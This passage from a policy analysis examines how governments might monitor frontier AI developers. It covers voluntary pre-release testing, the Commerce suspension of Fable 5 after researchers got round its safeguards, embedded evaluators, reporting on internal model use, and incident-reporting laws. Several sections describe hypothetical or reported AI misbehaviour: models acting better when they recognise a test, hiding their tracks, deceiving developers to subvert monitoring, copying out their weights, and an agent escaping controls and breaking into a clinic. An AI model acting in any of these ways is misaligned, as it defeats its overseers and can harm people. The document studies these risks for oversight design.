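3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners.
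5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The developer starts every stage that involves its own model, so if it never asks, the NSA has nothing to test. The order protects the company's confidential information and intellectual property in some detail, but it doesn't specify what "access" includes, so a developer could offer a model with its safeguards on and its reasoning hidden. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

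Thirty days is also a maximum, with no minimum. Suppose Alder, the invented developer whose model finishes training on August 13 and goes on sale on October 1, wants trusted partners to have the model on September 14. It could give the government access on August 15 or on September 11, and either would count as taking part. In the second case, a monitor that needs 30 days to analyse, decide and act would finish on October 11, ten days after the public launch.

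Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves open who will pay for the work.

The agencies met their deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret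 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the rules, since the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose its early access to American models even though the developers were happy to continue.

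### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, its newest public model, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) recounts what happened. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cyber tasks it should have refused. Commerce reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

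An anonymous White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do what the researchers had demonstrated, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

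The legal basis was export law. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses the letter, which Bloomberg published. BIS, the Commerce agency that had once planned to collect reports on training runs, used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export and takes effect without public consultation. The letter cited two provisions. The first concerns military-intelligence uses by a group of countries including Russia and China, but the letter identified no military use and covered nearly everyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

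Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that letting someone use them amounted to exporting them. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS has usually interpreted "release" to mean handing over something like source code, and treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable's users send prompts and get answers, but never receive its weights or code.

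Commerce's best reply is that a foreign lab could distil a model from its answers, so access might eventually give away the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source from it. That reading of the existing rules seems right to me, but the question is for the courts, and a lawsuit filed on June 23 raises it. Early on, Lawfare called the framework at least facially plausible. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of export law as unprecedented.

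To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and confine Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. These commitments come close to a federal reporting duty, but they were made in a private agreement from which other companies cannot learn what they would have to report.

OpenAI had previewed its plans for GPT-5.6 to the government. On June 26, at the government's request, it launched the model only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only and contradicts the clause against licensing. The first point is persuasive, but the second is less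 so because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce acted under a different law.

### What testers need

Testers need enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, access to the model's reasoning, some record of how it was trained, and permission to publish. Companies have given each of these to some testers, but rarely all of them to the same tester.

Time is the easiest to underestimate. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* concerns METR, which had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with the earlier o1. METR said that more effort would probably have drawn higher scores out of the models. For rare behaviour the shortage is worse. Suppose that an agent breaks out of its test environment once in 1,000 runs. Testers who make 100 runs have a

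1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

chance of seeing it happen. For a 95% chance they need about 3,000 runs. If each run takes eight hours, that is 24,000 hours of the model's time. With 30 days they would need about 33 copies running day and night, and with five days they would need 200. A company can therefore make the test impossible without refusing anything, simply by limiting how many copies the testers may run.

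CAISI does relatively well on safeguards, since developers frequently reduce or remove them for its tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the best example of access to model reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal that a model is treating its task as a possible test or planning to hide something. Each participating developer gave METR its most capable internal model with the raw reasoning visible, along with private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, then published a combined account that included only the private details the companies had approved.

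The training history matters because the finished model may not show what went wrong during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. No test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo therefore wants testers to have the same access as a developer's employees while the model is still being built.

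Companies are most cautious about publishing test results. If only the tester and the developer know a result, it can't trigger action by anyone else, and if a government office keeps its findings private, the public can't judge whether it acted on them. The 2024 agreements did not provide for publishing results, so the institutes published their two joint evaluations with no guarantee that more would follow.

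### Where a contract runs out

A company can refuse to sign a voluntary access agreement. The Congressional Research Service lists this first among the possible gaps in Executive Order 14409, followed by narrow criteria and reviews too short to find the risks. A monitor would know least about a new developer that stayed out.

A company that signs a voluntary testing agreement can still choose which model to hand over. OpenAI's practice with o3 was good, because testers saw both early versions and the launch candidates. Nothing obliges it to do the same next time, or to call the testers back if it trains the model further after they finish. Suppose Alder gives CAISI a version on August 15, continues reinforcement learning for three weeks and releases the result. CAISI's report would be accurate for the version it tested, but the public would be using a different one.

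A contract can also limit the scope of testing, for example by covering cyber skills but not biology, or a model's answers but not its behaviour as an agent. The tester can complain, but the developer can decline any request it thinks goes too far. The European Commission, by contrast, can require a provider to grant the same access its own employees have, and can fine a provider that refuses.

Finally, either side can leave a voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs with CAISI when the administration's priorities changed, and both stayed. If a developer withdrew quietly, a monitor that relied on CAISI's tests to watch its capability trigger might mistake the lack of bad results for evidence that the trigger had not been met. At the least, an agreement should require a company to announce that it is leaving and to name the models it has withheld from testing. I would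 want the same notice from the government, because its position on CAISI has changed more often than the companies' positions have.

### The case for voluntary access

Defenders of the present arrangement have a good argument about speed. The agencies finished the American framework two months after Trump signed the order, while the European Commission had to wait two years after the AI Act took effect before it could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. That is a long delay in a field where a new model can make a benchmark obsolete within months.

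They also argue that companies are more candid when nobody is forcing them. When a company receives a legal demand, its lawyers work out the smallest adequate answer. METR received internal models and raw reasoning from companies that could have refused, while the rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have required written answers but no models. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big companies, and that the partnerships could make rigorous testing easier. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said that CAISI brings technical and national security expertise that the company wants. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

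Defenders of voluntary access can also point to China, where compulsion hasn't produced tests for the dangers that worry Western governments most. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must, if the service could sway public opinion, assess its security and file with the authorities. The process concentrates on whether the service's answers break China's rules on content. It doesn't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so under these rules the regulator has no right to hear about a dangerous model that stays in the lab.

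But candour depends on companies trusting that what they share won't be used to punish them, and the June suspension damaged that trust. The department that shut off Fable 5 also houses CAISI. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing if disclosures to CAISI can trigger enforcement, and it recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what firms volunteer. There is no sign so far that companies have stopped. If anything, OpenAI shared more after June 12, probably partly out of fear, which can make a company cooperate for a while without making it candid.

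The defenders are right that testers and companies work better as partners, but a legal right to test needn't end that. The EU has both a voluntary code, which most companies have signed, and the power to demand a model from any provider that falls short. Anthropic has accepted a version of this for releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement, made after the suspension, that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent statutory process. A right to test would be a much smaller power than a right to block, and easier to use before a panic.

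### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29 was weaker. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that commits them to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside assessment, with no promise of employee-level access. CNA reported that the signatories agreed at their December meeting to have minimum standards for the internal controls by January 31, 2027.

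Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company. Accenture fits the independence requirement awkwardly, and METR's work is a better test of the pledge. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant commercial business with a lab should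 evaluate it. Anthropic has acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, but not an employee's general access. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

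Apollo's terms are the most useful for anyone drafting a similar agreement. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

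Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined. This provision is clever because a monitor could use a refusal to decide what to ask about next. But it works only if employees are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

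Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. A government monitor also needs to hear about an incident trigger within a day, whereas Apollo's published terms provide for two reports after months of work. So a monitor should ask for a clause that lets embedded evaluators call a named official as soon as they see a trigger condition, without first clearing the call with the company.

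## Seeing models that are used only inside the company

Embedded evaluators can examine models that the public has never seen, but most rules are tied to a sale or release. These include SB 53's transparency report, the EU Code's model report and the 30 days of government access under the June 2026 order. By the time these requirements apply, employees may have been using the model for weeks, including to train its successor.

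### The weeks before release

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gap between first internal use and release at weeks or months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023. The gap seems to have shortened since, but developers rarely publish the dates. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the public record shows only that the gap was at least three weeks, because METR had access for that long before the launch.

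Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to staff on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7, 42 days later. If the June order had already existed and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days of access before the announcement, that access would have begun on March 8, 12 days after staff got the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, so a rule triggered by general release would never have applied to it.

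An internal model can also be more dangerous than the version customers get. It may have access to the company's code, training systems and safety tests, and staff sometimes use variants without the usual safety filters. A misbehaving model, or a malicious employee using one, could corrupt the data that trains the next model or copy the weights out of the company. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would help competitors. The period of internal use would then grow longer just as it became more important. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that governments may recognise new weapons or cyber threats too late if automated research speeds up progress.

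### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53 is the main American law that covers this period. It requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty covers only catastrophic risks. O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) explains that such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A summary could meet this requirement without mentioning how much of the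 company's research is done by AI.

A quarterly summary can also be due after a model's release. Suppose a developer files on the last day of each quarter, starts using a new model internally on January 2 and releases it 42 days later, on February 13, the same interval as for Mythos Preview. The developer's next summary is due on March 31, 88 days after staff began using the model and 46 days after the release.

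Under the text that CounselStack publishes, Cal OES must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The law lets Cal OES and the attorney general forward incident reports and employees' disclosures to the federal government, but that passage doesn't mention summaries of internal use. CAISI therefore can't count on seeing them, although its staff are better placed than most to interpret them.

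New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same wording, so from January 2027 it will add another recipient but little new information. The EU Code is more specific. According to Delaney and colleagues, signatories must describe how a model has been used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and how they protect the model against insiders. But this description is part of the model report, so the AI Office receives it only after the period of internal-only use ends, and a company that never markets the model does not have to submit a report. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the Code only "hints" at internal deployment for AI research.

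None of these rules gives developers a template. Delaney and colleagues propose one based on means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. For a model that might misbehave on its own, the means are its skills, as measured by research and hacking tests. Evidence of motive includes logs of past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to break the rules. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well staff and software monitor it. The template covers employees in a similar way, including who has access and how the company vets them. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That would suit a monitor much better than fixed quarterly reports, provided the company had to send the report before it gave staff wide access.

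### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2026 the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal requirement that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the proposal to the work of the Super Intelligence Force, which was then shaping the government's relationship with developers.

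*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the August 2026 blueprint for federal regulation from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes disclosures modeled on the reports that listed American companies file with the securities regulator. Each developer would file confidentially every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The filings would go to a federal regulator, perhaps in the Commerce Department, which would publish an annual report of combined figures.

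The duty would apply to a company that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the duty has no revenue test, it would cover an investor-funded lab that the state laws don't treat as large.

Companies would report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research. They would also report how much of the AI's output people check, and whether the reviewers have enough time, information and authority to intervene. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the researcher hours that AI work replaces, but only as a supplement. Examiners could inspect the records behind a filing. Companies would face penalties for knowingly false statements but would be protected if they corrected an honest mistake.

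For the automation trigger, the blueprint is better than any existing law. The monitor needs the figure within a month, so the quarterly filing would be too slow by itself. The four-day filing could solve that problem, depending on what counts as a material change, which the blueprint doesn't define. A regulator could fix this by naming a few values, such as 25%, 40% and 50%, and requiring a filing whenever a company passed one.

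The proposal has no legal force. The Super Intelligence Force has until February 1, 2027, 120 days from October 4, to send its recommendations to the president. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the force was considering mandatory reporting. But Clayton's stated priority was incidents, so the force may leave out automated research.

### Measuring how much research AI does

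People who agree about what AI does inside a company may still disagree about what it means. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the start of a self-improvement loop where others see ordinary software tools. The two companies that have published the most on the question measure different things.

Anthropic's index is the share of its AI research and engineering that Claude "leads". That share, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Separately, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

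These findings can both be right. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. The research then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

which for 26% is about 1.35. To double the speed in this way, AI would need to do half the work, which is the level at which the automation trigger fires. The formula leaves out a good deal, since AI also helps with work that people lead, and a shortage of chips for experiments can hold everything up. Staff impressions can differ from both figures. Anthropic's employees reported an average productivity gain of four times from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*.

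OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is about what the system can do, so the company could make it whether AI did 5% or 60% of its research. The claim also depends on what counts as success. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would therefore cut the number of successful tasks of that length by more than half.

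The answer also depends on how work is measured. Suppose a lab completes 1,000 research tasks in a month. AI leads 600 that would each take a person two hours, and people lead 400 that take 20 hours each. By number of tasks, AI does 60% of the work and the trigger is met. By hours, it does 1,200 of 9,200, or 13%. Measuring by computing power could give a third answer, because one large training run that an agent starts may use more chips than thousands of small code fixes.

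Small changes in method can also distort a trend. Anthropic's February figure was under 1%, so its raters can't have wrongly credited Claude with as much as 5% of the work that people led. But they could have missed work that Claude led. If a newer model made the August ratings, or the company had changed its definition of "leads", part of the rise could come from the method. A monitor would need both months rated by the same rater under the same definition.

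Even with a perfect measure, it would be hard to predict when the trigger will fire. If Anthropic's share rose by the same amount each month, as assumed earlier, it would pass half early in 2027. If it had instead kept multiplying at the rate it did between February and August, it would have passed half by early October 2026. That kind of growth has to slow as the share approaches 100%, but two figures aren't enough to tell when.

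### Figures a monitor should be able to recompute

The Institute for Security and Technology objects that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In criticising OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, it warned that CAISI would develop the methods together with the companies it was measuring. This is a good reason to distrust any single score for self-improvement, but it is much less of a problem for records of who did what, which companies already keep for other purposes. The table combines measures proposed by ARI and by Charnock and colleagues with the records a monitor would need to recompute them.

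| Figure to demand | Records behind it | How to recompute it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads, by number of tasks and by estimated hours | Full task log, definition of "leads", each rating | Have outside experts rate a random sample |
| Share of research computing power that goes to autonomous work | Records of every job on the company's chips | Add up the jobs and compare the total with chip capacity |
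| Share of changes to the training process that a person reviews | Code and approval records | Count the approvals and the time spent on each |
| How long agents work without human direction | Session logs | Recalculate the typical and longest runs |
| Pace of progress | Benchmark results for internal models, with dates of first use | Rerun a selection of the tests |

The sample doesn't have to be large. If outside experts rated 400 randomly chosen tasks and found that AI led 26% of them, the true share would probably be between 22% and 30%. That is accurate enough to detect most errors that would affect the trigger. The monitor has to draw the sample itself from the complete log, since a company could otherwise choose the tasks.

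The review figures matter because a company could lower its reported share by having an employee approve everything AI does. Someone who approves 600 changes in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which isn't enough to understand a change to a training system. ARI therefore asks whether the volume and speed of the work allow a real assessment.

Benchmark scores are the weakest of these measures. Charnock and colleagues warn that the best tests of research skill are expensive to run reliably and that the strongest models may soon score close to the maximum. They suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

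Fist, Khan and colleagues also want the government to see more of this research. They wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and aren't sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They favor policies that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out not to be dangerous, and they think greater visibility qualifies.

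### The trade-secret objection

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep these figures private. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, explain that publishing how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run long before the model's release. Descriptions of how a company uses its models could give competitors ideas, and descriptions of its safeguards could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get round them. Publication could also reduce safety, because a public report that one company had moved many of its chips to automated research might push others to do the same.

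These are strong arguments against publishing the details, but much weaker arguments against giving them to a regulator in confidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend high-level public summaries, with sensitive details going only to regulators or trusted outsiders. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and require public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex, because it could help a malicious employee.

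Companies have already published some of this information. OpenAI has described using its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of later versions, and Anthropic has disclosed that staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

A company's confidential information is harder to protect when a monitor recomputes its figures. A company can report that 30% of its computing power goes to autonomous work without revealing how many chips it has, but an examiner checking that percentage needs to see the underlying totals. The monitor could send examiners to read the records on the company's premises and take away only the result and a note of how they reached it.

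Confidentiality won't help a company that worries about what the regulator will think. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that officials may find some internal practices concerning even if the public never learns of them. ARI argues that no developer should face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. But a company could still face one for the conduct it disclosed, so some companies would probably describe their practices as vaguely as the rules allowed.

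## Writing a duty to report incidents

Developers can file summaries of internal use on a schedule, but incidents are unpredictable, so a law that requires companies to report them must specify which events count and how soon to report them. Four sets of rules do this for frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice. The state laws share most of their wording, so a drafter can learn a lot from the few places where New York and Illinois changed California's text.

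### Which events count

In SB 53, the California Legislature recognised four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which in this law means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury";
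- deception of the developer by its own frontier model in order "to subvert the controls or monitoring", if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Unless somebody gets hurt or the damage passes $1 billion, a developer has to report only deception. It doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights if the thieves haven't yet used them to injure anyone. It also doesn't have to report that its agent broke into another company's network and read the customer records if the developer's own logs show what the agent did, because the agent has deceived nobody.

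The exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only if the test was designed to bring it out, so an agent that hides its tracks during an ordinary hacking test falls outside the exception. Even then, the developer has to report this only if it judges that the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 provides no way to measure that. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

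SB 53's whistleblower section defines an incident more broadly. It also counts weight theft that causes property damage, and it covers models below the compute threshold. This definition only helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't expand what the company must report.

Illinois and New York copied California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The bill that the New York State Senate first published was broader. It covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including some in which a model acted autonomously. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced it. The earlier test still left a judgement to the developer, but an event that caused no harm could have met it.

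The EU rules are the broadest of the four. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sorts serious incidents by kind of harm, including a "serious cybersecurity breach", which covers cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. This category requires no injury and sets no minimum cost. The agent that read the customer records would probably count if the breach was "serious", a term the Code's glossary doesn't define. Anyone borrowing from the EU should start from Article 55 of the Act. The European Commission (2025) explained in draft guidance that Article 55 deals with the most capable general-purpose models, while Article 73 deals with incidents in high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

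### Near misses and unreleased models

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. None of the four sets of rules requires a company to report a near miss as such. The Code defines the term, but its reporting commitment mentions near misses only once. A company reporting a serious incident must include any related patterns it has noticed since the model went on sale, which may include data on near misses. The AI Office won't learn this way about near misses that are unconnected to a serious incident.

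The Code applies to "the entire model lifecycle", so an incident during training counts if it is serious enough. Companies reporting under the state laws must say whether an incident was associated with internal use, so the drafters clearly had unreleased models in mind. But as the example of the invented lab Birch showed, a company can argue that a half-trained model isn't yet a frontier model.

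Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have sent NASA confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names and looks for patterns. It doesn't enforce flying rules. The Federal Aviation Administration does, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who broke a rule by accident and reported it to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or a pilot with another violation in the previous five years. In busy years NASA has received around 100,000 reports.

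The lesson for AI is to separate the office that studies reports from the office that punishes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats this as a basic design choice. In the United States, CAISI would be the natural counterpart to NASA, except that it belongs to the department that shut off Fable 5. Anonymity would also protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. One pilot is hard to identify among 100,000 reports, but with perhaps eight large developers in the country, officials could often guess which one had filed a report. Companies' protection would therefore have to come mostly from a limited promise not to punish them.

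### When the clock starts and how long it runs

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from either a determination that an incident has occurred or the moment the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The Illinois General Assembly kept the 72 hours but removed the determination as a trigger. The Code gives a company five days to report a cybersecurity breach, starting when it knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

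Suppose an agent belonging to Alder, the invented developer, escapes its controls on day 0 and breaks into a clinic's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. All four sets of rules cover this incident. The danger is over by the time Alder notices. An engineer reads the alert on day 5, the security team confirms on day 9 that the model did it, and the lawyers decide on day 20 that the event is reportable.

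| Rules | Earliest start | Report due | Latest start Alder could argue for | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Day 5 | Day 20 | Day 20 | Day 35 |
| New York | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 20 | Day 23 |
| Illinois | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 12 |
| EU Code | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 9 | Day 14 |

Under New York's text, Alder gains 15 days on a three-day deadline by arguing over when it starts. Illinois's version is better because a company can't delay the start by prolonging its legal review.

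For the incident trigger to work, the monitor must hear of an incident within a day of its detection. All three state laws require developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only to "an authority" suited to the incident. That might be the local police, so the monitor could still hear days later.

The Code's other deadlines are two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for breaches of fundamental-rights law. These deadlines are awkward because a company has to classify the harm before it knows which one applies, and early on it may not know what the agent did. The Code's rules for the later stages are much better. They call for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a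 final report within 60 days of its resolution. The state laws merely let a developer amend its first report if it learns more.

It is also unclear when Illinois's duty begins, because the act gives no start date for incident reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as dating the duty to January 2028, but the act attaches that date to safety frameworks and audits. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that the legislature passed the bill on May 29, 2026, so under Illinois's usual rule for bills passed before June, the duty should start on January 1, 2027.

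### What the report contains

California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event was associated with internal use. Illinois puts all four on its form but requires the developer to disclose only the first three. Alder could satisfy California by writing that on August 3 a model in internal use escaped its controls, that a patient was hurt, and that this was a loss of control causing bodily injury. An official reading this wouldn't know whether the agent was still running.

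The Code lists nine items and calls for seven of them in the first report. These include the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement, what the company has done, and what it recommends that the authorities do. A root-cause analysis follows later, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. The list is good for learning from an incident, but no item directly covers what access the agent has kept.

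A duty to report incidents doesn't help if the evidence is gone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's concern that the warning signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before a company becomes aware of it. The Code requires companies to keep the documentation they gather for at least five years, but it doesn't specify which raw logs they must save. The state laws have no rule on preserving evidence of incidents.

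### Who receives it, and who else finds out

Cal OES takes reports through a confidential online portal, and its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites members of the public to use it too. A company hacked by an AI agent can therefore report the incident, although Cal OES must review only developers' reports and may ignore the rest. New York's reports go to the new office in its financial regulator. Illinois sends reports to both its emergency agency, which responds to incidents, and its attorney general, who can sue, so that both learn of an incident at the same time. EU reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

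All three states may forward a report to the federal government, but none has to. This is a serious weakness for a national monitor, because a report that reaches California's government in time may reach the federal government late or never.

The state laws also allow federal standards to replace their own reporting rules. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that does so and breaks the federal standard violates state law, so a voluntary federal guideline could in principle become binding on any company that opted in. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, but California and Illinois wouldn't, so their state offices could no longer learn of incidents they now have a right to hear about.

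From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report that anonymizes and aggregates the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. These yearly reports go to legislators and governors, and the incident reports behind them are exempt from public records laws. There are so few developers that almost any detail would identify the company, so the offices may have to leave out most of what engineers at other companies could use.

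Developers have their own channel for faster warnings. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It reports that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear.

### What happens if a company stays silent

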